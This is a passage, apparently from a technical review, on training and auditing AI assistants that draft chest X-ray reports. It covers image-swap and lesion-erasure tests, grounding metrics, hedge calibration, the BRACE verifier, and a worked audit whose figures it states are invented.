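The second row shows that fine-tuning an assistant on more questions with correct images, as most developers do, made mirages almost universal. Adding blank images to the training fixed the model's responses only to blank images, and it still described more than 90% of the wrong ones. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions didn't carry over to missing evidence either. The model had to be trained to decline the same question when the image didn't match.

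All of these tests used short-answer questions. Writing a report is harder, because an X-ray may be good enough to show a large opacity but too poor to rule out a fracture. The assistant would need to report the opacity and decline to rule out a fracture, but TIDE teaches it to accept or reject the whole image.

### Combining the four interventions

Each intervention addresses a different fault in a draft for the patient with a cough and a fever:

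| Intervention | Fault it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Clean targets | "New opacity", without an earlier X-ray | Misread images, and errors by the verifiers |
| Findings or regions first | "Pneumonia", without any description of the opacity | Conclusions that bypass the findings, and errors that pass from one step to the next |
| Trained hedges and confidence | "Pneumonia", stated flatly on weak evidence | Confidence that doesn't respond to the image |
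| Practice in declining | "Opacity", when the X-ray never arrived | Another patient's X-ray, and refusals of good images |

None of these systems marks each statement in its report as an observation, an inference or a context statement. CAMEO comes closest, but it uses its labels to choose training material and then discards them. A developer could have the model label each statement as it writes the report and give a separate confidence score for each claim, whereas ConRad gives only one score per sentence.

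If the budget allows only one change to the training data, cleaning the targets is a sensible choice for an assistant that drafts reports, because the other methods would reinforce any errors left in them. ConRad would reward confidence in an unsupported claim that a finding is "new" as long as the reference report contained the word, and ARIVE's reasoning examples would include a justification for the claim.

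The order of training also matters. When Ahmed and colleagues ran TIDE's two stages in reverse order on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the matching stage undid much of what the model had learned about declining, and the mirage rate returned to between 51% and 58%. Fine-tuning on a hospital's own reports could have a similar effect. A developer should therefore include blank and wrong images in the last round of training, and test with them again after every update.

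## Checking that the separation is real

An assistant's labels don't prove where its statements came from, so a developer or buyer has to test what the statements depend on. An audit can do this in five steps:

1. Split a sample of drafts into single claims, and label each one as an observation, an inference or a context statement.
2. Check each claim against a ground truth that suits its kind.
3. For observations, change the image and see whether the claim changes. Have readers check the marked region.
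4. For inferences, ask whether the stated findings support them. Then edit a finding and see whether the conclusion changes.
5. For hedges, group the claims by phrase and compare each group with what the patients turned out to have.

### Splitting the drafts and choosing a ground truth

A language model can split the assistant's report into claims. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, told a small model to put one finding about one body part in each claim and to keep every negation and hedge as written. If the model shortened "cannot exclude pneumonia" to "pneumonia", the audit would test something the assistant never said. They also told the model to keep comparisons with the finding, so "stable 7 mm nodule" stays whole. An auditor should change that rule and split off "stable" as a context statement. The sorting rules given earlier then determine the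 label for each claim.

| Kind of claim | Ground truth | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A second reader who looks at the same image without the draft, and a third if the two disagree | Readers differ on some terms, such as "air bronchograms" |
| Context statement | The referral, the chart or the earlier scan | The source can be wrong too |
| Inference | Biopsy, culture, a later scan or the course of the illness | Many patients never have the test |

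An inference can be wrong even when readers agree on it. Tests such as biopsies and cultures are better evidence, but they don't always settle the question. A biopsy can settle "adenocarcinoma", but a negative culture doesn't rule out "bacterial pneumonia", so the auditor should count a claim like the second as unresolved.

Doctors also order more tests when a report sounds worrying, so the inferences with known outcomes will be an unrepresentative sample unless the auditor follows every patient for a fixed period.

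### Taking the evidence out of the image

Accuracy on ordinary images can't show that a model used them, which is also the lesson of the mirage score. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) keeps the question and varies the image:

| What the model receives | What an unchanged answer suggests |
|---|---|
| No image, or a plain gray one | The text was enough to produce the answer |
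| The right image, cut into squares and shuffled | The model relies on texture more than on anatomy |
| A similar image with a different correct answer | The model isn't using the detail that matters |

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends measuring both how far accuracy falls and how often the answer changes when the model is given the wrong image. These measures can move in opposite directions, since a model can gain more accuracy from the right image while changing its answers less often.

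Blank images are a weak test of report generators. In *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026), five models given a blank image wrote reports without any abnormal findings. The paper describes a normal report as a reasonable response. An audit should count it as a failure, because "no pleural effusion" is an observation that a blank image can't support, and such a report could falsely reassure a doctor when an upload fails.

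A more precise test removes only the finding. For the patient with a cough and a fever, the auditor would erase the opacity from the X-ray and leave the referral unchanged. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) did this with 219 images, including colonoscopy frames with polyps and chest X-rays. Software filled in each lesion to match its surroundings. For a control version, the software filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion untouched. A model that answers "absent" whenever it notices editing would do so for both versions.

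Their measure, the evidence sensitivity gap, is the share of erased images for which the model answers "absent" or refers the case, minus the same share for control images. If a model did this for 55% of erased images and 15% of controls, the gap would be 0.40. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.

Nine commercial models were correct on 83% to 89% of the original lesion images, but they still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of the images with the lesion erased. None reported a finding on a plain gray image, so all nine would have passed a blank-image test.

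Some erasures may have left part of the lesion visible. Specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 erasures they checked, but the models still reported the finding 43% of the time on those 20. The questions also named the finding ("Is there a polyp in this image?"). A request for a report doesn't do this, although a referral can similarly suggest a finding.

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images. It reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present. But on pairs of unedited frames from the same colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than before this training. An assistant trained on edited images therefore needs to be tested on unedited ones, such as X-rays of one patient taken before and after a pneumonia cleared.

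*Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) describes experiments by Cheng and Subramanian in which replacing the real image with a blank one made less difference as the model received more of the preceding report. Auditors should therefore include claims from the end of long reports, where the assistant may be continuing its own text.

### Checking the marked region

Some models mark where an observation appears on the image. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, trained a chest X-ray model to write grounded reports, in which each sentence contains at most one observation. If the observation has a definite location, the sentence comes with one or more boxes marking it. Observations such as "no pneumothorax" and "diffuse opacity" need no box.

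The same team built RadFact, which uses a language model to check whether a radiologist's report supports each sentence of the draft. It also checks the boxes, and accepts them if at least half of the marked area falls inside the matching boxes in the reference. Suppose a draft has ten sentences with boxes, the reference supports six of them, and four of those six have correct boxes:

- Logical precision is 6 out of 10, or 60%.
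- Grounding precision counts only the supported sentences: 4 out of 6, or 67%.
- Spatial precision requires both the sentence and the box to be right: 4 out of 10, or 40%.

RadFact also runs in the other direction, from the reference to the draft, to find omissions.

On one test set, MAIRA-2's grounding precision was 68.8% and its spatial precision was 33.5%. A vendor who quoted only the grounding precision would leave out every box attached to a false sentence.

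A radiologist reviewed 20 of the model's reports and accepted 123 of 135 sentences (91%) without changes. RadFact's logical scores on the same test set were lower, somewhat above 70%. The reference reports leave out some true details, which lowers RadFact's scores, but a reviewer who starts from the draft may also accept too much. Of the radiologist's 25 corrections, 15 were for omissions, which a reviewer can't find by checking the bounding boxes.

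A box in a plausible place is weak evidence that the model used the image. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, 2026) tested this with findings that radiologists had marked on a set of chest X-rays, placing each finding at its usual location without using the image. This placement covered the center of the radiologist's box 93.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for MAIRA-2 on the findings it named. Some findings, such as an enlarged heart, are nearly always in the same place. On a second collection, the usual location worked only 65% of the time, compared with 86.5% for MAIRA-2. A buyer should ask for this comparison before accepting any localization score.

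The CheXTR system first predicts a list of findings, each with a location, certainty and severity. A separate component then writes the report. If that component is a fixed template, the report can't include an abnormality that isn't on the list, so an auditor can score the findings separately from the wording. CheXTR's regions covered the center of the radiologist's box 96% to 100% of the time, but these regions are anatomical areas, such as a zone of the lung, and don't trace the lesion.

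*Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026) combines text and location in one score, in which the overlap between two boxes counts for more when the findings match. A single score makes it easier to rank models, but an auditor needs to know whether the text or the location was wrong.

Another approach is to alter the marked region. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, split a response into phrases, find a likely region for each, alter that region and ask the same model again. A phrase that stays the same is suspicious. Their software combines this test with a measure of how well the phrase matches the image. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so a buyer could use it on a commercial product. However, true negatives and diffuse findings may barely change when one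 small region is altered, so they still need a human reader.

That reader should mark the region for "opacity" before seeing the assistant's box. Otherwise the box may persuade the reader, as region marks did in Prinster and colleagues' experiment.

### Testing inferences by editing the findings

The simplest way to check an inference is to compare the report's findings with its impression. *RadHiera* (2025) requires every positive label in the impression to also appear in the findings. Like the agreement measure in *CLARIFID*, this rule penalizes a report with "opacity" in the findings and "pneumonia" inferred from it in the impression.

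Language models can make a looser comparison. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) checks whether the conclusion is consistent with the findings, and gives examples of errors such as the wrong side, site or severity. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) checks for statements that contradict each other and interpretations that the report's text rules out. Both approaches could accept a conclusion of "bacterial pneumonia" when the finding is only "opacity", because the two don't conflict. An auditor should therefore allow three answers: the findings support the conclusion, contradict it, or do neither.

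To test whether a conclusion depends on the findings printed above it, the auditor edits one item at a time and has the assistant write the impression again. Suppose the original impression was "probable pneumonia, likely bacterial given the fever":

| Edit | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Remove the opacity from the findings and the image | "Pneumonia" disappears or becomes much less likely |
| Remove the fever from the referral | "Pneumonia" becomes less likely and "bacterial" disappears |
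| Remove an old rib fracture from the findings and the image | No change |

The third edit is a control, like the one in the lesion study. The auditor should also rerun the unedited case several times, because the wording of some models' output varies by chance.

Removing the opacity from the written findings but not from the X-ray gives a less clear result. If "pneumonia" stays in the impression, the assistant may be reading it directly from the X-ray, and a radiologist who corrected the findings would wrongly expect the impression to change too.

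### Measuring stated certainty

The auditor has to find hedges before testing them, and a search for words such as "possibly" will miss some. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a CT report that excludes a clot in the lung's arteries "to the lobar level". The phrase sounds definite, but it leaves open whether the smaller arteries contain clots.

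Their model, PECertainty, sorts the impressions of such reports into definitely positive, definitely negative and probable. Training first compares pairs of reports so that those with the same certainty get similar internal representations, then fits a classifier to those representations. With only ten training examples per category, the F1 score was 0.80, but the test set had just 35 reports and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 0.94. On 420 reports from another hospital, the model separated certain from uncertain reports with an F1 of 0.77.

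PECertainty isn't enough for a calibration check. It puts "probably a clot" and "probably no clot" in the same category because the researchers had too few examples of each. It also measures only how certain a report sounds, so the auditor still has to find out which patients had a clot.

### Scores that compare a draft with a reference report

Many developers skip these steps and score each draft against a radiologist's report. In *GREEN* (2024), a language model compares the two, sorts the errors into six types, such as a false finding or a wrong location, and labels each error as clinically significant or not. The score is the number of matched findings divided by matched findings plus significant errors, so five matches and one significant error give 0.83.

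Such scores need a baseline. Seibold and colleagues assigned the same normal report to every patient in two collections. It scored 0.160 on GREEN in the Boston collection but 0.615 in OpenI, probably because many OpenI patients had normal X-rays. The most common report in the training data scored 0.649 on OpenI, and no model given a single frontal X-ray did better. A good score on such a collection is therefore almost no evidence that an assistant can see an abnormality.

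The choice of reference report also matters. For *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite reference reports in 12 ways, such as condensing the normal findings, changing the hedges, or replacing "no pleural effusion" with "pleura appear normal". Radiologists compared 480 pairs and found a difference that could change treatment in only 1.2% of them.

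Rewriting the references still changed the scores. One draft's GREEN score fell from 0.833 to 0 when the reference summarized the normal findings instead of listing them. With the original Boston references, the model Libra was significantly better than CheXOne on RadCliQ, another widely used metric. It was significantly worse with six of the 12 rewrites, tied with four and better with two.

Jeong and colleagues advise choosing references that follow the reporting style the hospital wants, and testing models against several equivalent versions. This is especially relevant to an assistant that separates observations from inferences, because its drafts will be worded differently from the hospital's old reports. Its score could therefore fall even as its reports improve.

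In another study from the same month, Huang and colleagues judged reports claim by claim using Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. For each claim in one report, Jev classifies the other report as supporting it, contradicting it or not addressing it. A longer version adds separate fields for whether the claim is negated, whether it is hedged, and whether the other report negates or hedges the same finding. It also covers the type and clinical significance of any discrepancy.

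The extra fields barely brought the scores closer to radiologists' error counts. On 100 pairs of reports, the rank correlation was 0.573 with one question per claim and 0.582 with all seven, compared with 0.448 for GREEN and 0.580 for *RadMatch*. For clinically significant errors, *RadMatch* did better, at 0.491 against about 0.34 for both versions of Jev. Counting the findings in the two reports gave a correlation of 0.288 with total errors, since longer reports offer more chances for error.

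The scoring rule uses the negation fields but not the hedge fields, so a missing hedge might not lower a draft's score. An auditor could still use the hedge fields to list the claims that the radiologist hedges but the assistant states flatly.

Jev's probabilities need calibration before anyone sets a threshold on them. Researchers had planted errors in 17% of the sentences that Jev gave almost no chance of containing one. Most of those errors were probably typos and repetitions, which a judge of medical facts can ignore. All of these methods compare text with text, so if the radiologist missed an opacity, an assistant that correctly reports it will lose points.

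### BRACE: checking a statement against a report and a source

Some assistants also cite a textbook or website for what they write. The cited text can be accurate in general but wrong for the patient. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) presents BRACE, a method for training verifiers that read both the patient's report and the cited text. A verifier should accept a statement only if both support it.

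BRACE builds four kinds of training example. For a patient whose report describes a normal heart, they would be:

| Statement | Cited text | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Cardiomegaly is absent" | Describes a heart of normal size | Accept |
| "Cardiomegaly is present" | Describes an enlarged heart | Reject, because the report disagrees |
| "Cardiomegaly is present" | About something else | Reject, because the citation gives no support |
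| "Cardiomegaly is absent" | About something else | Reject, because the citation gives no support |

The first example also forms a pair with an example from another patient. The statement and the citation stay the same, but the second patient's report describes an enlarged heart, so the correct decision changes to "reject". Other pairs change only the citation.

The second row of the table is essential because a verifier trained without it could get every example right by checking whether the citation supports the statement, without reading the report.

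The researchers used MIMIC-CXR reports and Radiopaedia articles. A program labeled the findings in each report. Two language models chose the supporting sentences, and a third wrote additional supporting sentences. The researchers tested 42 verifiers, ranging from 0.1 to 284 billion parameters, on five chest X-ray datasets from the United States and Spain. They set each verifier's threshold so that it accepted 90% of properly supported examples.

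Verifiers trained with BRACE accepted an average of 23.9% of AI-written statements that contradicted the patient's report, while verifiers trained without contradicted examples accepted 83.0%. General language models with no special training also checked the report fairly well, accepting 23% to 38% of these statements. They were much worse at checking citations, accepting 83.0% (the same figure by coincidence) of statements that agreed with the report but whose citation gave no support. Verifiers trained with BRACE accepted 16.9% of those.

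Standard tests would have missed the first failure. They remove or replace the citation and check whether performance drops, but it drops even for a verifier that ignores the report. A word-counting program with no access to the report had an AUROC of 0.966, higher than every general language model. It scored exactly 50% on the patient pairs because its input was identical for both halves of a pair. The verifiers trained with BRACE scored 90% to 93% on the pairs from MIMIC-CXR. Anyone buying a verifier should ask for a paired test like this one.

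The verifiers were less reliable on statements from six actual report generators. Verifiers trained with BRACE accepted 27% to 58% of the contradicted statements. Verifiers can also reject true statements. The search software found no supporting sentence for 1,444 of the 1,845 statements that agreed with the report, so a strict verifier should reject those 1,444.

Two radiologists agreed closely with the automatic labels for the reports, but both confirmed only 19% of a key group of Radiopaedia sentences as real support. The method also had mixed success outside medicine, where a version that checked recipes for allergens accepted 49% of the contradicted statements.

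BRACE covers seven findings, each either present or absent. It has no category for location, severity, change or doubt, and it treats a finding that the report doesn't mention as absent.

For an assistant that drafts reports, the main limitation of BRACE is that it needs a radiologist's report and doesn't use the image. That report doesn't exist yet when the assistant writes its first draft. If a developer supplied the draft instead, BRACE would compare the draft with itself, and every statement would match. BRACE is better suited to auditing old drafts after radiologists have written their own reports, or to checking later text, such as a patient summary. Even then, it would repeat any mistake the radiologist made.

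### A worked audit

Suppose auditors take 1,000 claims from 100 chest X-ray drafts and find out whether each is true. All the numbers here are invented. An inference counts as false if the patient didn't have the condition, even if the draft hedged it. The margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of claims:

| Kind of claim | Claims | False | Error rate | 95% margin |
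|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation that something is present | 100 | 15 | 15% | ±7 points |
| Observation that something is absent | 600 | 6 | 1% | ±1 point |
| Context statement | 100 | 9 | 9% | ±6 points |
| Inference | 200 | 60 | 30% | ±6 points |
| All claims | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | ±2 points |

Three in ten of the assistant's inferences are false, and so are 15% of its reports of seeing an abnormality or other feature. Its overall accuracy is still 91%, high enough for a buyer who wanted 90% to approve it, because the total includes 600 routine negatives with an error rate of only 1%. If the developer made the assistant write another 1,000 negatives with the same error rate, overall accuracy would rise to 95% without any improvement in the rest of the report.

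The auditors then test the 85 correct observations that something is present. They keep each referral but replace the X-ray with a normal one from another patient, and the assistant repeats 30 of the observations. Those 30 were true of the original patients, but the assistant would have written them anyway, so they don't show that it can read an X-ray. The auditors also need a separate list of abnormalities that the second reader found and the draft left out, because the table includes only what the assistant wrote.

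The 60 false inferences aren't all failures, since about half of the diagnoses that a draft calls "possible" should turn out to be wrong. The auditors therefore group the 200 inferences by phrase and compare them with Memorial Sloan Kettering's definitions:

| Phrase | Stated probability | Claims | True | Share true | Sampling error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with | Above 90% | 100 | 74 | 74% | 4.4 points | 65–83% |
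| Probable | About 75% | 60 | 44 | 73% | 5.7 points | 62–85% |
| Possible | About 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 7.9 points | 40–70% |

The sampling error uses the same formula without the 1.96. With perfect calibration, there would be at most about 45 false inferences: 10 for "consistent with", 15 for "probable" and 20 for "possible". The excess comes from "consistent with", which had 26 false inferences. The other two phrases fit their definitions, although with so few claims, "possible" could mean anything from 40% to 70%.

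The hospital could have its software replace "consistent with" with "probable". Diagnoses in the combined group would be correct 74% of the time, close to the stated 75%. But the assistant would have no phrase for a nearly certain diagnosis, and the auditors would need new cases to confirm that the change works.

The real margins are probably wider than these because claims about the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. The auditors should therefore calculate the margins by resampling whole patients, as Seibold and colleagues did. Even if every claim were independent, narrowing the margin for "probable" to 5 points would take about 290 claims with known outcomes.
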